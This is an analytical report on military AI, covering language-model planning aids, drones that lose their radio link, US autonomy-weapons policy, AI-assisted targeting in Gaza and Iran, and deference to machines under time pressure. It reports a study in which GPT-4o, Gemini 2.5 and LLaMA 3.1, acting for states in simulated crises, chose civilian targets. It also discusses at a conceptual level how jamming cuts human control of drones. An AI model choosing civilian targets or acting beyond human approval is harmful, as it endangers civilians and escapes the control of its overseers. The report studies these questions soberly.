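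Their solution is to group similar plans and show the best plan from each group. With seven platoons, the fewest that could stop the enemy in their scenario, the program sorted its plans into 51 groups, and only two of the groups contained a winning plan. A commander can infer from this that the defence depends on a few positions and that asking for reinforcements may be wiser than looking for a better layout. With ten platoons, more groups contained winning plans.

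Grouping only partly solves this problem, because all 51 groups are ways of placing platoons to meet an attack. None involves withdrawing to a better line or blowing up a bridge. Nguyen's "starting point" carries a similar risk, because people who improve a draft tend to keep its basic idea. A staff could guard against this by sketching one plan of its own before opening the software's list. That would use up some of the minutes the software saves, which is reasonable when the operation is next week but probably not when a missile launcher is about to drive off.

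### Would the plan be lawful?

A plan can be tactically sound and still illegal. The laws of war require forces to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and the DASH viability rates do not show separately how many plans followed that rule.

Drinkall, at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested how often language models choose civilian targets. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 acted for opposing countries in 90 simulated crises across three regions, choosing actions turn by turn. Every model chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, almost four times Gemini 2.5's average of 0.90, although a buyer might treat the two models as interchangeable.

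Drinkall also scored each strike for the harm it would do to civilians, and the average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A tester who asked each model for only one plan at the start of a crisis would have missed most of that rise.

All three models are old, and Drinkall tested the public versions without claiming to predict how military versions behave. Drinkall compared the models only with one another, so the results don't show whether human planners would have done better. The results are still relevant to procurement because Scale AI has adapted Meta's LLaMA 3 into a military product for generating courses of action. Scale AI's tuning may have made the model's choice of targets better or worse.

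Drinkall concludes that choosing a model amounts to choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. Under Hegseth's thirty-day target, the Pentagon would face that choice again with every new release. Simulations like these need no human crew, so the Pentagon could repeat them on each model before a headquarters plans with it.

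## What happens to human control when communications are jammed or cut?

The pilot of an armed drone can refuse a strike only while the radio link works, whereas a staff officer can refuse a plan drafted by a language model at any time before signing it. Once the link fails, the outcome depends on what the pilot has already decided and what the designers programmed the drone to do next.

### How a link fails

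Most drones use three radio signals. One carries the pilot's commands to the drone, another carries the drone's video back, and a third, from navigation satellites such as GPS, is used to work out the drone's position. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which compares drone software in Ukraine, Russia and the United States, calls the link to the operator a "tether". Electronic warfare, terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth can all cut it.

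A jammer drowns out a signal by transmitting noise on the same frequency. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a pilot flies a drone towards a tank 10 kilometres away, and the tank carries a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. Halfway there, the drone receives both signals equally strongly. One kilometre from the tank, the jammer's signal is 81 times as strong as the pilot's, and at 500 metres, 361 times. Real links can tolerate some noise, for instance by hopping between frequencies, but they are most likely to fail close to the target.

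A drone can lose its link without any jamming when it flies low. Over flat ground, a drone at 100 metres has a clear line of sight to a ground-level antenna up to about 36 kilometres away. At five metres, that distance falls to about eight kilometres, so a pilot ten kilometres away loses the video feed as the drone dives.

Jamming affects whichever receiver is near the jammer, so a drone's command and video links can fail separately. A jammer on the target tank may block the pilot's commands while the video still gets through, so the pilot can see the strike but no longer stop it.

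### What a drone can do next

Designers choose in advance how a drone responds to a lost link. It can fly home, although an enemy may follow it back to its crew. It can circle until contact returns or its battery runs out. It can abort by landing, disarming itself or diving into an empty field. In these three cases, the drone strikes nothing unless someone regains contact. Designers can also let it finish the strike its pilot assigned or look for a target itself.

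Many drones have no plan for losing their communications link. According to CSIS, most uncrewed systems that lose it fall out of the sky or drift off course. This endangers people below, so finishing an assigned strike can be the safer choice.

Three functions can move on board, and each leaves people with a different amount of control.

The first is navigation. A drone without GPS can compare the ground below with stored images, or estimate its position from its own movements. Small errors grow with distance, so a drone that is two degrees off course misses by about 350 metres after ten kilometres. A person still chooses the target. Russia's Shahed-type drones mostly fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch. CSIS reports that Russia sent about 5,300 of them against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. Preset coordinates are enough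 to hit a fixed target such as a power station, but not a truck that has since moved.

Terminal guidance steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight. The pilot marks a target, such as a truck, on the screen, and image-tracking software steers the drone towards it even if the link then fails. The pilot chooses the target from live video, usually seconds before impact, but cannot reverse the choice without a link.

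The last function is selecting a new target. A person describes what the drone may attack and where, and the software decides which object fits, without anyone approving the individual target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says such weapons are appealing because people expect them to work where degraded or blocked communications would stop traditional ones.

Software designed only to follow a target can end up selecting a new one. Suppose a truck doing 40 kilometres an hour disappears behind trees, in an area with five similar trucks per square kilometre. After ten seconds it could be anywhere within about 110 metres of where it disappeared, and there is an 18 per cent chance that another such truck is in that circle. After a minute the circle covers about 1.4 square kilometres and almost certainly contains another one. If the software then locks on to the first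 truck it sees, that may be a different truck.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

The best-known figures on terminal guidance come from CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar, who reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of Ukrainian strike drones from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a crew would need on average 1.3 drones per hit instead of almost seven.

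These ranges are broad, and they do not come from a trial in which the same crews attacked the same targets with and without the guidance. Crews may save the better drones for good weather and clear targets. The starting point is also uncertain. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI reported in February 2025 that 60–80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through the drone's own camera, failed to reach their targets. The remaining 20–40 per cent is twice Bondar's baseline. From the midpoint of that range, 30 per cent, a rise to 75 per cent would be a two-and-a-half-fold increase instead of a fivefold one.

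The upper figure may be optimistic too. Terminal guidance cannot save a drone that is shot down on the way or whose motor fails, and a success rate of 75 per cent leaves only one drone in four for all such losses. A large gain is still plausible, because the link tends to fail at the point where terminal guidance takes over. The hit rate does not measure how often a drone struck something its pilot had not chosen.

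According to CSIS, by 2026 drones carried out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and Ukraine was using hundreds of thousands of them every month. Target recognition and navigation aids had become routine there. CSIS does not report how many strikes were completed without a link, so the 80 per cent figure does not measure autonomy. In July 2025, the software company Auterion announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 Pentagon-funded AI guidance kits. If Ukraine uses 200,000 drones a month, that is enough for about five days.

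Evidence of drones that choose their own targets is thinner. CSIS states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that can plan its route, navigate without GPS, find a target and choose how to strike it. It names Russia's V2U as the closest. But later in the same study, it states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The two statements may rest on different definitions. A crude drone that flies a fixed route and dives at the first vehicle it recognises would not meet the end-to-end definition, but it would still select and strike a target without further human action, which is the main concern for human control.

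### The drone on a glass thread

Pilots can sometimes keep control of a drone despite jamming, without making it autonomous. Since 2024 both sides in Ukraine have flown drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries commands and video, so a radio jammer has no effect. The pilot gets a clear picture until impact, even when the drone is behind a hill, and can turn it away at the last second if a civilian steps into view.

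The spool of fibre adds weight that could have gone to explosives or batteries, and trees and wreckage can snag the thread. The drone can fly no further than the fibre's length, commonly 10 to 20 kilometres, which is enough to reach a trench or a supply road near the front but not an airfield 500 kilometres away.

Fibre also saves no labour. CSIS counts three to six people involved in hitting a target with a single first-person-view drone, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, a payload engineer and a commander who decides whether to strike. A force that wants one person to run twenty drones will want autonomy even if nobody ever jams it. Jamming creates a real need for software in the last 500 metres. A shortage of pilots, or a wish to launch more drones than pilots can fly, is a separate reason for autonomy and should be justified separately.

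### An approval that grows old

A person approves a strike based on what they can see at that moment. While the communications link works, that information is seconds old. Once the link is lost, the information behind the approval becomes increasingly out of date until the weapon hits something or aborts.

Suppose groups of civilians enter an area at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one group arrives within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/2).

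| Time since a person last looked | Chance that civilians have arrived |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.3% |
| 5 minutes | 4% |
| 30 minutes | 22% |
| 1 hour | 39% |
| 2 hours | 63% |

The 22 per cent is the chance that the officer's information is out of date, not that the weapon kills somebody, because civilians who arrive may stay well away from the target or leave again. But they seldom arrive at random. Shelling of the next village may send fifty families down the road at once, and the jamming may be part of the same attack.

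The table separates terminal guidance from target search. A drone that loses contact 20 seconds before hitting a marked truck is acting on nearly current information, while one that circles for half an hour looking for any truck that fits the target description is relying on a person's earlier judgment about a place that may have changed since.

Militaries have long used weapons that strike some time after a human approves the attack. A cruise missile may fly for an hour after launch, and nobody can call back an artillery shell. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) places AI in a long line of aids, from Second World War bombsights to bombs that steer themselves to coordinates, each of which took over more of the aiming. With the target recognition now in development, operators define the set of targets and the "kill box" in which the weapon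 may attack. Kahn considers it a mistake to treat a human in the loop as protection in itself, because people rely too heavily on the machine anyway.

The comparison with older weapons is fair for a drone flying to a marked target. It is weaker for a drone that searches for targets, because nobody has studied the particular truck it finds the way the planner of a cruise missile strike has studied the building.

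### Control at launch

If nobody can intervene during the strike, people have to exercise control before launch. Under American policy, a person has to judge the conditions in which the weapon will be used and choose to launch it, but the weapon may then act on its own (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The person controls the weapon largely through limits on area, duration and type of target.

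A commander who knows that the link will probably fail can let the weapon search for longer, at the same risk to civilians, by giving it a smaller area. In the example above, a limit of five minutes keeps the chance of a civilian arriving at 4 per cent. If arrivals are spread evenly over the area, a quarter of the area gets a quarter of the arrivals, so the weapon could search it for 20 minutes at the same risk.

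How well a limit on target type works depends on how often the software mistakes something else for the target. If it wrongly flags one harmless vehicle in a thousand, a drone that passes 20 of them has a 2 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and one that passes 200 has an 18 per cent chance. An analyst with a link to the drone could look at the picture and reject the flag, but without a link the drone attacks. Some target types, such as air-defence radars, are much safer than others, such as trucks. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, searches for the signals of these radars, which few civilian objects resemble.

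An enemy can also undermine the limits set on a drone. False satellite signals can make its navigation system place it inside its permitted area after it has left, and a decoy can pass as a permitted target. The onboard clock is much harder to tamper with from outside, so a short time limit is the most dependable of the three.

Human Rights Watch (2023) doubts that judgment before launch is enough. It prefers the word "control" because it covers "both the mental judgment and the physical act" needed to prevent harm. Limits set at launch preserve the operator's judgment, but the operator can no longer act once the link is cut. Supporters of such limits can reply that a pilot with a blurred picture and four seconds to decide can still act but can't exercise much judgment. Both points hold, and which matters more depends on how long the weapon flies alone and how much the area changes during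 that time.

### The lost-communications clause

The United States once had a written rule for weapons that lost communications. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original Directive 3000.09, covered semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets a person has selected, on unmanned platforms. It required designers to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, such a system "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an "authorized human operator" had not already selected. Under this rule, a drone that lost its link could still strike a launcher its pilot had marked, but could not select and attack another target on its own.

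The version now in general circulation, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), does not contain the clause. It mentions degraded communications only in a list of possible causes of failure.

The deletion had a limited effect because the 2012 clause was never an outright ban. A weapon that did not meet it needed the consent of three senior officials instead of ordinary approval. The 2023 text has much the same effect. It still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, and it requires senior review for most weapons with any autonomous mode. A drone built to start choosing its own targets when the link fails has such a mode. Under the Department of Defense's definitions, an operator can select "that formation of tanks" as a target but not "any tank of this model", which is a general class.

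When the department dropped the clause, it did lose an explicit instruction for what happens when the link fails. Engineers now have to work that out from definitions. The 2023 revision also changed which weapons need senior review. The old rules let supervised autonomous weapons defend bases and vehicles without that review only where people were present. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, points out that those people could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The new rules extended this exemption to weapons defending remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles with nobody nearby. If jamming cuts off the supervisor, there may be no one able to shut the weapon down.

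The 2023 text adds a limit on area to the older limit on time. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its limits must end it or get further input from its operator. A drone without a link cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement.

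President Trump ordered another revision of the directive on 5 June 2026, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. Neither NOTUS nor CSIS mentions any instruction on lost communications in describing the order, so it is unclear whether the revision restores the clause. The directive does not require a human in the loop, although a defence official told NOTUS that under it a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Horowitz (2025), who worked on the 2023 update, complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials keep citing a rule that does not exist. For a weapon out of contact, the official's statement could be true only if "in the loop" includes the person who launched it.

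Congress may adopt a firmer rule. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a committee draft, finished in June, that would require a way to intervene or terminate and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. A strict reading would rule out any weapon that keeps searching for targets after its link fails, but a looser one would allow a weapon whose off switch works only while the radio does. A timer that ends the search when contact is lost would cover the case where the switch no longer works.

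### When a headquarters is cut off

Staff officers can lose their link too, even without an enemy attack. On 24 July 2025 a software fault shut down Starlink, Delta's usual link to the front, worldwide for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, reported that it was down along the entire front.

A headquarters that uses AI models on distant servers loses them in such an outage unless it keeps a model of its own, and large models are hard to keep locally because they need so much memory. A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, each of which takes about half a byte in compressed form. A model with 30 billion parameters therefore needs about 15 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has, while one with a trillion needs about 500. The staff therefore falls back on a smaller model, which will usually make more mistakes and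 different ones. The different mistakes are as much of a problem, because officers who have learned where the large model goes wrong have to learn again during an attack. The sensible remedy is to practise regularly with the network switched off.

A better local model would not solve the problem of old data. When the link fails, the headquarters has only the last copy of its map. If launchers stay in one place for forty minutes on average, only about 5 per cent will still be where the map shows them after two hours. Unless its software discounts each sighting by age, a model asked for a plan will write one for the empty clearings as fluently as it would if the launchers were still there.

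Losing communications also cuts off information that protects people. The target list is still on the local drive, but the message that an aid convoy has entered the valley never arrives. If an officer approves rockets against any confirmed launcher in that valley on Monday and the link fails on Tuesday, the permission still stands on Wednesday, even though the reasons for it may no longer hold. Permissions that expire unless someone renews them would address this, but they would let some launchers escape.

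Armed forces have long used mission command, which lets a lieutenant make decisions when the radio is dead. Delegating those decisions to a weapon that has lost contact is different. A lieutenant who sees families on the road can conclude that an earlier permission to attack no longer fits the situation, while a drone can do so only if its developers anticipated such a case when writing its software.

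A lieutenant whose platoon is cut off also has blind spots. The platoon may be under fire, with no lawyer and no intelligence beyond what it can see, and it cannot know that the colonel has just agreed to a local truce. So a commander has to decide beforehand what a cut-off unit may do alone. Returning fire is an easy case, but a strike near a village, which would normally need approval from above, is a hard one. In that case, the cautious default is to hold fire unless waiting would get people killed.

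Units also handle isolation better if they are used to deciding for themselves. CSIS notes that Delta developed to meet the needs of frontline soldiers rather than to let one commander micromanage the whole force. A platoon that has asked headquarters about every target for a year will be badly prepared to decide alone when it loses contact.

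## What happened to human review when targeting sped up in Gaza and Iran?

The Israeli and American officers who approved air strikes in Gaza and Iran had more information than they could read and, by several accounts, too little time to read it. Both armed forces say that people approved the targets, but how much those people checked is disputed. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials or from the armed forces' own statements.

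### Gospel and Lavender

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) bombed Gaza with the help of several AI programs. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings as targets. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, infers from public accounts that Gospel looks for places that recur in satellite images, phone data and informants' reports about a militant. Such a place will often be the militant's family home. Lavender proposes people as targets by searching for attributes that the IDF associates with membership of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Where's Daddy? alerts the IDF when somebody on Lavender's list comes home, according to The Conversation.

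The best-known claims about these programs come from two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. Their 2023 investigation, as Amoroso and colleagues summarise it, reported that software had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, a 730-fold increase. An anonymous source compared the work to a factory, complained there was "no time to delve deep into the target", and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated.

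+972 Magazine's 2024 investigation *'Lavender'*, by Yuval Abraham, reports that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, the Israeli army relied almost completely on the program of that name, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. It says officers did not have to check thoroughly why the program had picked a name. The investigation was based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with the program (The Washington Times, 2024). One source said that reviewers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was a man (quoted in Longreads, 2024).

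At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours, or about 46 eight-hour days for fifty analysts. An army that wanted the longer check could have assigned more analysts or bombed fewer people each day. Both estimates assume that somebody reviewed every name, which nobody has established, and the 37,000 names do not represent 37,000 strikes.

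The investigation also reported that Lavender was wrong in about one case in ten, sometimes marking people with only a loose connection to a militant group, or none. If that share held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking the target's sex would have caught few of these mistakes, because it could not distinguish militants from other men. Two sources said that in the early weeks they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one low-ranking militant, so one mistaken name could lead to many deaths.

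Even the 10 per cent figure depends on who counts as a militant. According to the same sources, Israel's signals intelligence unit widened Lavender's search criteria early in the war. Elliott imagines very broad criteria that would pick out any man of fighting age connected to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. Software could apply those criteria perfectly and still give an analyst almost no information about whether the man was a lawful target.

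### The Israeli military's answer

The IDF disputed Abraham's account the day it came out, describing Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". According to Elliott, the IDF also maintains that its targeting draws on several sources of information and complies with the laws of war.

Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, say the software's suggestions are only a preliminary step, and that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then review them in a "target room". Mimran adds that these reviewers sometimes send a suggestion back. If this account is right, the 20-second review was one check among several. In April 2024, Elliott noted that the IDF had not explicitly denied the 20-second figure. Critics of the 20-second account have mostly questioned its anonymous sources or pointed to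 these later checks, without offering a different measured time. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

Elliott tried to test the later checks against the IDF's own numbers. The air force reported hitting 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of bombing, or 36 an hour. From Mimran's estimate that the responsible command had at most 50 lawyers available, Elliott guesses that about ten were reviewing targets at any one time. If so, each would have had roughly 17 minutes per target, which Elliott thinks is too little for diligent review. It might be enough for a rocket-launching site that lawyers had examined before, but hardly for a block of flats.

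Cox, a former US military lawyer who had reviewed thousands of target files in Afghanistan, objected in a comment below the article. Cox had sometimes prevented civilian deaths by raising a concern, but considers a lawyer's review of every file a best practice that large-scale war does not always allow, so its absence does not show that a force is careless. Elliott replied that many of the first week's targets were probably not urgent, since Israel had no ground troops in Gaza to protect and the main threat was rockets. Cox is right that a missing review proves little, but Elliott's point is more important, because an apartment building would still have been there the next day, leaving time for a longer check.

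At the reported 100 targets a day, Gospel would have needed 36 days to produce the number of targets the air force hit in the first four. Most of those early targets must therefore have been on file already or have come from elsewhere. A Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald cites two people familiar with the operation, who said that AI then rapidly refilled the IDF's "target bank" so that the campaign could continue uninterrupted. On this account, the software mattered more for sustaining the pace of the bombing than for starting it.

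The Jerusalem Post, citing the same investigation, also reports that senior Israeli officers disagreed about whether the software's recommendations got enough scrutiny. Ynet quotes a statement that the tools have "minimized collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate.

### A thousand targets in the first day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the White House's total of 13,000 targets for the first 38 days included more than 2,000 command posts and related sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. The White House called every target legitimate, although The New York Times and others reported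 destroyed civilian buildings.

Officials have consistently said that people made the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". A source told The Independent that Claude, then part of the Maven Smart System, did not decide what to strike. Matthew Fecteau, an Army officer giving his own views, writes in *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026) that analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review it and commanders decide. Fecteau also concedes that operators may increasingly "validate model logic rather than independently challenge it".

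In May, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told Congress that Maven and the department's data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He also wrote that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen "from weeks to hours". The two claims presumably cover different parts of the work. Software may assemble a target file in seconds while headquarters still need hours to agree who strikes what. Neither figure measures how long a person spent deciding whether a target was lawful, and Stanley does not provide one that does.

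Leaders of the House defence committees did not know how the military was using AI in Iran, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, though Representative Rob Wittman was confident that a human was in the loop. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Wittman and the witnesses could all be right, because an officer can approve every strike without checking any of them, but the witnesses' warning does not establish that this happened in Iran.

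### Why 86 seconds is not a review time

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. A single team would have that long for each target if it approved them all, one after another, on the day they were struck. Each target could get much more review time if several teams worked in parallel or approved targets in advance.

| Targets to review | Time available | Teams | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
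| 1,000 | 24 hours | 1 | 86 seconds |
| 1,000 | 24 hours | 20 | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 | 48 hours | 20 | 58 minutes |
| 100 | 24 hours | 20 | 4.8 hours |

The last row assumes that reviewers had already cleared 900 of the targets before the war. Many fixed targets in Iran probably had been reviewed earlier. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the US military has built up its target list over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise it. People then normally check each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The review times in the table are also averages, and a sensible team might spend ten seconds on a radar in the desert and three hours on a bunker next to a hospital.

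According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That seems to conflict with a list compiled over decades, and with Albergotti's finding that AI mainly helps find unknown or moving targets. Both accounts could be true if the software was mostly retrieving and ranking entries that people had written years earlier. In that case, the term "AI-generated target list" describes how the list was sorted and doesn't identify who first decided that a building was military.

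Early preparation helps little, however, if the record has since gone out of date. A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that once a building is in the database, nobody necessarily reviews it again until commanders consider striking it; the check before the strike may therefore be the only one in years.

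### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The bombing had begun roughly an hour earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school stood on the same block as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and had once been part of the base.

Counts of the dead differ. Iranian officials told The New York Times that at least 175 people died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, of 168 children and 14 adults. The conflict research group Airwars spent months searching public sources and identified 157 victims by name, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger and 34 were adults, most of them school staff (Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). Airwars' figure is best treated as a minimum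 because it includes only people the group could identify.

The most firmly reported cause is outdated intelligence. By 11 March, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). Officers at US Central Command had derived the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data. The school had been walled off from the base years before, and a 2018 satellite image already showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

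CNN's sources describe a more deliberate failure, in which senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's own software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

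In September, Bloomberg added reliance on AI to the list of causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter's summary of that investigation, overstates the findings in its headline. Bloomberg's sources, officials involved in an unreleased review, named AI as one cause among several. They said that Maven had cut the time for building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes, and that some Central Command staff had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, which it did not do. Hegseth had also cut the command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official looked at the site before the strike.

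Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people missed. This suggests that such a check was technically possible and that the software had until then done more to speed up preparing targets than to check them, though adding the function is not an admission of fault.

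Albergotti's sources blame people, not AI. Analysts had overlooked public information about the school, including Iranian business listings, and changes in satellite images. Albergotti thinks AI would probably not have made this mistake. Officials likewise told The New York Times that new technology was probably not to blame. These accounts are compatible with Bloomberg's. People mislabeled the building years before anyone used Maven for it, and a faster process then gave them less chance to notice the error.

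It is harder to resolve whether commanders ignored a warning or staff waited for one that never came. If commanders overrode an alert, adding more alerts would not have saved the school. If staff relied on Maven to warn them and it had no such function, a better program might have saved it. Both may have happened, because a database can flag a file as old while the planning software fails to detect that the file contradicts a later note. Outsiders cannot tell until the Pentagon publishes what each person saw on the screen.

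The United States chose when to attack, and buildings don't move, so the time pressure was largely self-imposed. Fifty analysts could have spent half an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 targets and finished in ten hours. The best argument for haste is surprise, since Iran's air defences and mobile missiles would have become harder to hit once the war had started. But that is a much weaker reason to hit every building on a naval base before someone had looked at a recent photograph.

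The Pentagon has not published the findings of its inquiry. The outside officer leading the inquiry submitted a report to Central Command in April, and the command has held it since. Cohen also reports that nobody ordered the last stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that stage and needed more time because the failures went back years. In July, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had still not directly accepted blame, and President Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

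### Where did the saved time go?

Faster software can give people more time to think about each target or let them strike more targets. Suppose a targeting staff works a combined 90 hours a day. Each target takes an hour of data gathering and half an hour of checking, so the staff gets through 60 targets a day. Software then cuts the gathering to five minutes per target.

| Commander's choice | Targets a day | Checking per target |
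|---|---|---|
| No software | 60 | 30 minutes |
| Software, same number of targets | 60 | 85 minutes |
| Software, same length of check | 154 | 30 minutes |
| Software, shorter check | 540 | 5 minutes |

A rise in strikes doesn't by itself show that review got worse. In the third row, each target gets the same attention as before, but the number of mistakes still rises. If the half-hour check lets through one wrong target in a hundred, the staff used to approve about three wrong targets every five days and now approves between seven and eight.

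Officials in both countries say or imply that the software left people more time and better information for judgment. That is plausible for part of the work. Cukor's estimate of how long people used to spend gathering data suggests that software could save a lot of time, and Mimran's account of lawyers sending targets back, if accurate, means that they used some of that time for review. The first four days of Israel's bombing also weaken the idea that software caused the haste. The air force hit targets more than eight times as fast as Gospel reportedly produced them, so commanders evidently wanted a very high pace anyway. Without the software, they might have bombed just as fast for a while, with even less checking.

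But most of the evidence suggests that commanders spent much of the saved time on more strikes. AI refilled Israel's target bank, and the bombing continued. Superiors reportedly judged Israeli staff by the number of targets they produced, which encouraged them to keep checks short. In the United States, Hegseth cut the staff whose job was to look for civilians. A department that wanted to use the saved time for judgment would have kept them. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, a former senior US military official said that the pressure to produce targets grows in any conflict. After about two weeks, the prepared list runs low and commanders start to ask how fast the staff can generate more.

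The evidence that checks also got shorter is weaker. For Gaza, it comes mainly from six anonymous officers who spoke to one journalist, although their accounts are detailed and the IDF has not published review times that would refute them. For Iran, several news organisations have reported haste, and Bloomberg's sources said staff had far less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars. None of this reporting includes measured review times for each target.

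### Records that would settle it

Targeting software could record when a reviewer opened each file, which images and reports the reviewer looked at, and when the approval came. If Israel and the United States kept such logs, they could replace most of the calculations above. The logs wouldn't prove that a reviewer read an open file, but they would show when a file was open too briefly, such as for 20 seconds, for anyone to read much of it. Duty rosters would show how many reviewers were working, and the same records from an earlier campaign would show whether reviews had become shorter.

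For Lavender, the most useful figure would be the number of names that reviewers rejected. If one name in ten was wrong, careful reviewers of all 37,000 should have rejected about 3,700. A few dozen rejections would support the "rubber stamp" account, while several thousand, each with a recorded reason, would support the IDF's. Investigators would also need the criteria Lavender used at the time, since a broad enough definition of a militant would give reviewers no grounds to reject any name.

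For Iran, investigators would need to know, for each first-day target, the date of the newest image that someone had checked, every warning about old intelligence, and who overrode it. Central Command already has interviews with service members involved in the Minab strike, but sources told CNN that it has "locked down" the material and lets only a handful of officers see it. About two dozen Democratic senators have asked for an unclassified account. If that account included the number of other first-day strikes that went ahead despite a warning, Congress could tell whether the strike on the school was a single lapse or the result of a rule commanders applied to the whole target list.

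## Does time pressure make people defer to the machine?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed the plane was an Iranian fighter descending towards the ship. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. According to the US Navy's investigation, the system's recordings showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while people in the control room reported that it was descending. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

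During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews twice shot down friendly aircraft that their systems had misidentified as missiles. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery's software classed a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The crew accepted the label and fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classed as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. British investigators concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. They also found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

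Neither the airliner nor the Tornado was attacking anyone, although both deadlines seemed to come from the enemy. The software error that mislabeled the Tornado as a target also gave the Patriot crew their one-minute limit. An operator therefore had to doubt the label before thinking there was time to check it.

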